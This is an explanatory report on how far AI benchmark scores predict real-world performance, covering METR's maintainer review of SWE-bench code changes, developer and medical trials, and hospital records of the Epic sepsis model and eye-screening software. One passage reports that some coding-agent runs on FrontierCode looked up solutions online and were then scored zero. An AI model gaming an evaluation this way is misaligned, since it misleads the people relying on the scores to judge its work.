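|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 5.2 |

A deduction of 24 points would be roughly right for Sphinx but 19 points too small for pytest. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each. The pytest project may be harder for AI, or its reviewer may have been stricter than the others.

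The gap also varied between models. METR converted both sets of marks into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person takes to do a task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Changes that passed | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 | 4 |
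| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers, who found its code quality much weaker than that of the Claude models. Multiplying every model's test-based horizon by the same number could not change the order in this way. However, the horizons are rough estimates, because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take people similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond the data. The horizons based on the maintainers' decisions also appear to leave out the adjustment for strictness, which would make them too short.

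### Limits of the review

Some features of the study made the AI models look worse than they might in use. The human changes were final versions that had already been through review, while the AI changes were first attempts. All the AI changes came from a single scaffold, and METR notes that its scores tend to be lower than those developers report for their own models.

Other features of the study helped the models. Maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, even though a real project might require tests, and METR removed stray debugging files before the review.

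Other factors may also have affected the results, but it is unclear in which direction. The issues were old, so a maintainer might have recognised the original fix. The reviewers also couldn't run the automated checks that normally accompany a code change, although they knew the AI changes had passed a grader. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. Maintainers may also change their standards as AI agents write and review more code.

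### Were accepted changes improving?

A factor measured on older models will work for newer ones only if acceptance rises in step with test scores. METR fitted a straight line to each and found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. When the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's issues, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

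Some readers concluded that acceptance had not improved at all since early 2025. One reanalysis left out each model in turn and predicted its acceptance rate from the other four. A flat line had an average squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a rising one. These are typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points, a very small difference. A flat line also has an advantage with only five models, because one unusual model can easily throw off a slope fitted to four.

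Other readers replied that GPT-5, the only OpenAI model, was the unusual one, and that they saw steady improvement without it. METR's breakdown of the rejections gives this reading some support. Acceptance hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for code quality. Code quality then improved in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Such progress would not raise the number of accepted changes until no reason to reject a change remained.

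The evidence for a large gap is strong, but five models are too few to settle whether the gap was growing. A publisher would need to know that before applying the 0.58 to a model from 2026.

The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, said gaps of two to ten times close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, the sixfold gap in Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon would close in about 8 to 16 months. Maintainers would then accept what the tests accept today, but the newest model's test score would also have risen and might need just as large a correction.

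### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer review with 2026 models. The nearest follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. The maintainers also wrote the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it. A change scores zero if it fails any of these conditions; otherwise it gets a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

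In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. This code fails the maintainer's conditions, though it would pass an ordinary test of the output.

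Opus 4.8 had the highest score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores suggest that merge standards were still difficult for newer models to meet, but they don't provide a new adjustment factor, because Lu and colleagues don't report how the same changes would have scored on tests alone. They also chose the tasks to be hard, a language model judges some of the criteria, and Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents. The benchmark has since changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that this revision gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

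SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, reports two marks for the same models. It places AI agents in a simulated software company, where information about each assignment is scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflicts. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

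The 63% figure counts tests and the 8% figure counts assignments, so their ratio, about 0.13, is not a valid multiplier. If an assignment required passing six independent tests and a model had a 63% chance of passing each, it would complete only about 6% of assignments. A large gap can therefore appear even when both figures use the same standard.

### Is a merge the right standard?

A maintainer's approval is closer to field performance than a test result, but maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. Many of the tests that came with the changes also passed on the old code, so they could not have confirmed that the changes worked.

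Merged AI code also needs somewhat more repair later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged AI changes and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If METR's maintainers missed faults at a similar rate, a standard based on how the code performs after the merge would widen the gap further.

Counting merges can credit an AI with someone else's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 AI changes by hand, concludes that merge decisions alone are not enough to judge an agent, because reviewers' comments and people's own edits also affect the result. The maintainer review avoided this problem by judging each model's unaided first attempt.

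### The earlier study of 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already compared the two standards on a smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects in METR's trial of developers working with AI. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts (± 19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

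| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, changes that passed the tests had about as many problems as changes that failed. At least for this model, a buyer could therefore learn little from a better test score about whether the documentation was adequate.

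Only four of the 15 changes in the earlier study had passed the tests, so its result of zero out of 15 differs less from the later study's findings than it appears to. If the true acceptance rate for passing changes were 39%, as in the later study, reviewers would still reject all four about 14% of the time. The earlier study also applied a stricter standard. All four changes lacked adequate tests, a flaw the later study told its maintainers to overlook. The original fixes were also longer in the earlier study, averaging more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later one. One of METR's researchers cautioned against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

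The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to make each change ready to merge. For the four that passed, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had typically spent on an issue. By these estimates, a change that isn't ready to merge may still save a developer time, unless checking it uses up the time saved.

### Cleaner and messier tasks

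A stricter standard accounts for only part of the difference between tests and real work, because real tasks are also messier. The paper that introduced time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result, since no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks.

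That criticism is fair for the level of performance in early 2025. But success rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks improved at similar speeds, so the paper's estimate of the rate of progress may hold for both. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the penalty for messiness doesn't include the effect of the stricter standard that maintainers apply. Nobody has measured the two effects together, and multiplying them could count some failures twice.

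Familiarity with a project also affects how long a task takes. In the same paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. For example, adding comments to ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The AI models failed that task in all 30 attempts. Overall, the models' success rates matched the predictions based on contractors' times rather than maintainers' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. It also describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work.

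Automatically scored tests are hard to build without this bias because developers can train their models on any task that a program can mark, as one of the method's lead authors explains in a note (METR, 2026). To avoid overstating performance in use, an evaluator would have to make more realistic tasks of this kind than the AI companies do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The problem that METR found in code that passes its tests may therefore be larger in work with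 no clear test to pass, even for recent models.

### When tests understate ability

Test scores can also be too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of test faults found by examining records of what agents did. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In other tests, agents lacked a tool they needed, and adding it often improved results by more than 10%.

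They also examined how often agents could complete the same task five times in a row on τ-Bench Airline, which simulates customer service for an airline. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the benchmark had understated this rate by nearly 50%. An adjustment factor that only lowers scores would make this kind of understatement worse.

Test scores also depend on how much text an agent can use to work through a task. Evaluators usually limit this text to a set number of tokens (short pieces of words). Kirgis and colleagues cite 2026 results in which scores kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the limit, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of points.

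Suppose a model scores 40% with a million tokens per task and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, so that it scores 60% with 100 million. Publishing only the 60% would mislead a buyer whose product limits each task to a million tokens. If the developer published only the 40%, that would understate what the model could do for a buyer willing to pay for more.

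## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Maintainers who re-mark AI code judge what a model produced on its own. But most people use AI while doing a job themselves, and they decide what to ask it, which answers to check and what advice to ignore. A randomised trial can measure how much AI changes the result. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, and then compare how well each group does.

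Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. People who use the model get 70% right, and similar people without it get 65%. A benchmark measures only the 90%. The 70% is field performance, and the 5-point difference is what a buyer gains from the model. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this gain utility and defines it as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal caused by using the AI.

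Some people do worse with a tool than without it, so its utility can be negative. Multiplying a test score by a positive factor cannot predict such a loss, because the result is never below zero.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known loss of this kind comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study involved 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

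The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though almost everyone had expected them to take less time.

| Source of estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

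The developers predicted reasonably well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. A vendor that checked an adjustment factor by asking satisfied users could therefore get even the direction of AI's effect wrong.

The 19% figure is already adjusted for task difficulty. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the AI group had by chance received slightly harder tasks, according to estimates the developers made beforehand.

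Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects (over a million lines of code on average) and the unreliability of the AI's output.

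Few programmers work under those conditions, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising. Their results are compatible with large gains from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about the trial, suspected that the developers were still learning the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the one person with over 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier trials had found gains among people with no more practice than these developers had. About a quarter of this small group worked faster with AI, although the group was slower on average.

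### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
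| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

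In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 70% on the other four, so the total falls from 10 hours to 6.6, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves the four tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial and submits only the other six, the measured time saving will be 10%.

Other problems make the estimates less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more volunteers. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran an AI agent often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR still believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the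 size of the increase.

The sign of a correction for AI can change within a year. In July 2025, a correction based on the first trial would have led buyers to expect a slowdown. Seven months later, the best estimate for ten of the same developers was a time saving of about the same size. The flat deductions on American fuel economy labels lasted more than two decades and became inaccurate, but cars never started doing better on the road than in the laboratory.

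Better tools may not be the only cause of the change. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the early-2025 data, estimated what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects in medicine and economics do. Even with no progress in AI, the results could range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more. If the effect does vary that much, the original finding was not a safe basis for an adjustment factor, even in 2025.

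### People seeking medical advice

A trial led by researchers at Oxford gives the clearest comparison between a model alone and people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to get help from a language model or to use any other source they liked.

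The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than the comparison group.

A publisher could summarise this trial by the ratio of field performance to laboratory score, which is about 0.35, or by the gain from having the model, which was nil. The ratio seems like a useful, if severe, correction, but someone who saw only a corrected score of 33% might still conclude that the chatbot was worth consulting, because that figure doesn't include how well people do without it.

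The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return (Nature Asia, 2026). Medical benchmark questions contain all the relevant facts, but a person with a headache has to know which facts are relevant, and finding that out is part of what doctors are trained to do. Bean and colleagues also conclude that simulated patients failed to predict these problems, so a second language model would not have been a good substitute for the people in the trial.

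The models date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the trial with newer ones. A current model might produce better follow-up questions, which would help with the failures the researchers saw, but it is hard to guess how much of the gap would close.

Trials with doctors have had more mixed results, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions. In one trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials. Doctors know which facts matter, so they should be better than the public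 at describing a case. Their main difficulty may be deciding when to accept the model's answer.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests can also predict performance poorly when the job involves physical skill. Leading models had outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work.

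The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Assessors who didn't know which group a participant was in judged whether that person had completed each task. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks.

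Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Completion was higher with AI on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

This result is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. There were only nine successes across both groups, so the confidence interval for the ratio between their completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models probably gave a modest benefit but not a large one. The trial does rule out the simplest reading of the written tests, which is that a beginner with an expert-level model performs like an expert.

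### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, good test results carried over to practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

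The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, so a rise would have suggested that using one reader instead of two for most scans was unsafe. The interval cancer rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

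| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI therefore caught about 81% of the cancers in its group (6.4 / [6.4 + 1.55]), compared with 74% under standard reading. False alarms did not rise significantly, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but that is roughly 82 cases against 93, and the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test only whether AI was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it was not. Finding the extra cancers at screening helps only if they would otherwise have caused harm. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up would be more convincing, since a real benefit should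 eventually reduce the number of advanced cancers.

Even this large trial did not produce a clear result at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

AI helped here and not in the medical advice trial most likely because its job in this trial was close to its job in the test. The software received the same kind of scan in both, and nobody had to decide what to tell it. A fixed rule based on its score assigned each scan one or two readers, and trained radiologists still looked at every scan.

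The test score alone would not have predicted the 44% cut in reading, though, because that cut depends on the rule for assigning readers as well as on the software. Researchers usually summarise such software by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen scan with cancer a higher score than one without. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past scans, compares four systems on Norwegian data and reports AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928.

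The same study compares version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). An upgrade would probably send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, but might send few more of those that radiologists tend to miss. The trial tested only the older version, so its results can't confirm this.

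### What trials cannot show

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. It treats a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks, setting and AI system, not about the effects of AI in general. The MASAI trial therefore supports a claim about version 1.7 of its AI system, used by Swedish radiologists under one reading rule. A hospital with fewer specialists or a different rule would have to argue that its circumstances are similar enough for the result to apply.

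The guidelines also ask for stronger statistical evidence than most fields do. For a new causal claim, they set a p-value threshold of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large no more than once in 200 trials. The interval around METR's 19% slowdown implies a p-value of about 0.03, or one in 33. If the effect stayed the same size, METR would have needed roughly 400 tasks to meet the threshold. The trial would still have been worth publishing, but a regulator would be rash to base a correction on it.

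It is also hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. Four of the 76 people in the biology trial's internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Such cheating makes AI look less useful than it is, and will probably become more common as AI spreads into ordinary software.

People who are used to AI may also get worse at working without it. Rush pointed out in his reply to Willison that if developers lose their old skills, AI will appear to speed them up more, even if the tools stay the same. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore distinguish two comparisons. A company can compare what its staff do with AI to what they would do today without it, or to what they did before they had it. The first comparison shows what the company would lose by cancelling its AI subscription, and the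 second shows whether buying the subscription was a good idea. A trial that switches AI on and off between tasks makes only the first comparison.

A trial may also measure something other than what the buyer cares about. Time is easy to record, but METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* shows that AI can speed up people's old tasks, speed up the tasks they choose once they have AI, and raise the value of their work by substantially different amounts. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold speed-up, but the project gains very little if the dashboard is only a minor convenience.

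When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures may be too high, since the developers in the first trial greatly overestimated their own speed. METR staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

The most serious limit of these trials for adjustment factors is that each trial usually tests only one or a few systems, while a factor has to relate many test scores to many field outcomes. METR piloted a design that would help in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned every participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to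 match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Nobody in this design has to give up AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part. The design also links a difference between two models to a difference in what people achieve with them, which is the relationship an adjustment factor would describe. But the pilot compared only two models on one task, which is too few to test whether that relationship is a straight line. Without a group that had no AI, it also can't measure how much either model helped.

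## Records of AI systems in use

Hospitals and software companies that already use AI keep routine records of what it does, often covering hundreds of thousands of cases. Researchers can compare those records with the developer's published performance figure. But because nobody assigned the AI to users at random, it is harder to tell what caused the results than in a randomized trial.

### The Epic sepsis model

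The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell that sepsis is developing. The model was released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

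Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model's lead over guessing was 0.13, compared with at least 0.26 in the range Epic reported, a loss of half or more. Multiplying the middle of Epic's range by about 0.8 would give the same AUC, but that factor makes the loss look smaller because it includes the 0.5 that guessing scores.

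A hospital model for detecting sepsis raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, and doctors had already treated many of those patients in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also make the model miss even more cases. The AUC would stay at 0.63, because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

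### Two definitions of sepsis

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

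The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. A warning at that point is of little use to the doctor. The 0.63 matters to a hospital that wants early warnings, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's.

### Five tools at many hospitals

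*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered external validation studies of Epic's prediction tools. Five tools had more than one such study.

| Tool | Outcome predicted | Epic's AUC | Pooled outside AUC | Cases in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | Move to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 542,983 |
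| Sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 922,754 |
| Readmission model | Unplanned return within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 145,595 |
| End-of-life index | Death, usually within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 217,885 |
| No-show model | Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 93,863 |

All five tools come from one company, yet the gap ranges from 0.01 for the deterioration index to 0.15 for the no-show model. A deduction that suited the sepsis model would make the deterioration index's score far too low.

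Performance varied about as much between hospitals as between tools. In one study, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The pooled AUC had a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but that interval applies only to the average, and five of the eleven sites fell outside it.

The pooled AUC of 0.76 for the end-of-life index is also misleading because it combines different groups of patients. One study, of older adults, included 99% of the patients and found an AUC of 0.82. The other two included only cancer patients and found 0.73 and 0.71. The pooling method gives small studies a lot of weight, so 0.76 doesn't describe either group well. Cancer patients are probably harder to rank because nearly all of them are seriously ill.

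Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the pooled figures too high. For a tool as widely used as the sepsis model, publication bias could also make them too low, since a failure makes a more interesting paper than a success.

### Version 2 of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one regression equation, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 past visits. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

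*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. It counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient's organs were failing and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The table uses the alert threshold that would catch 60% of cases at each site.

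| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside results roughly matched Epic's figure or exceeded it. If a regulator had taken the gap for version 1, about 0.145 from the middle of Epic's range, and subtracted it from the middle of the range for version 2, the estimate would have been 0.70, well below the lowest result from the four sites.

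Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Version 1's scores partly overlapped the range that Epic had originally claimed for it. The 0.63 from the 2021 study is not a fair baseline for version 2's improvement, because the new study included emergency department patients and used a different definition of sepsis, and both changes may have made the task easier.

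The last column of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that period, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, the remaining cases were about 70% of the total, so a threshold that catches 60% of them catches only about 42% of all cases.

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer there (1.8% of the visits analysed, compared with 6.4% at Oregon). Thresholds also don't transfer between sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of the cases it could catch with its own.

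In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using version 2 of the Epic sepsis model and more than 100 were still using version 1. Anyone who publishes a correction for the model therefore has to say which version it applies to.

### One score per stay or one per alert

The AUC also depends on whether researchers score the model once per hospital stay or every time it makes a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for version 2, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals had not retrained the model, and staff never saw its alerts.

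| Method | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Once per stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Every hour, looking eight hours ahead | 0.62 | 24 |
| Every hour, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | not reported |

Scoring each stay once favors the model. For patients who develop sepsis, this method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. Patients with sepsis stayed nearly a week, but the others typically left within five hours, which gave the model much less time to raise a false alarm about them.

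Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. Tuttle and colleagues think muting did so much damage because early false alarms silenced the later alerts that would have been useful.

Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86, when they scored individual predictions with a four-hour horizon. Retraining may explain some of the difference. Tuttle's team also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the fact that sepsis usually begins soon after arrival probably didn't raise the model's score.

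The per-stay result can help a manager who wants a daily list of patients to watch, while the hourly result is closer to what a nurse who has to answer each alert will experience.

### Seven algorithms for eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so patients need regular eye photographs. Several companies sell software that analyzes these photographs and flags patients who should see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives figures for the two systems approved in the United States at the time. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of patients with the disease that it flags) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share without it that it clears). EyeArt's maker reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. An earlier study of more than 100,000 visits, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with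 the EyeArt System*, reported 91.3% and 91.1%.

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms that screen for diabetic retinopathy on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, without excluding any for poor quality. Measured against the decisions of the veterans' own screeners, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%.

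The screeners make mistakes too, so experts regraded a sample of 735 visits without seeing the original grades. Measured against the experts' grades, the screeners had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only one algorithm did about as well on both (80.5% and 81.3%). Two others caught more cases, with a sensitivity of 92.7%, but raised more false alarms. Most worrying, one algorithm missed 26% of patients with the most advanced form of the disease, while the screeners missed none of those whose images were readable.

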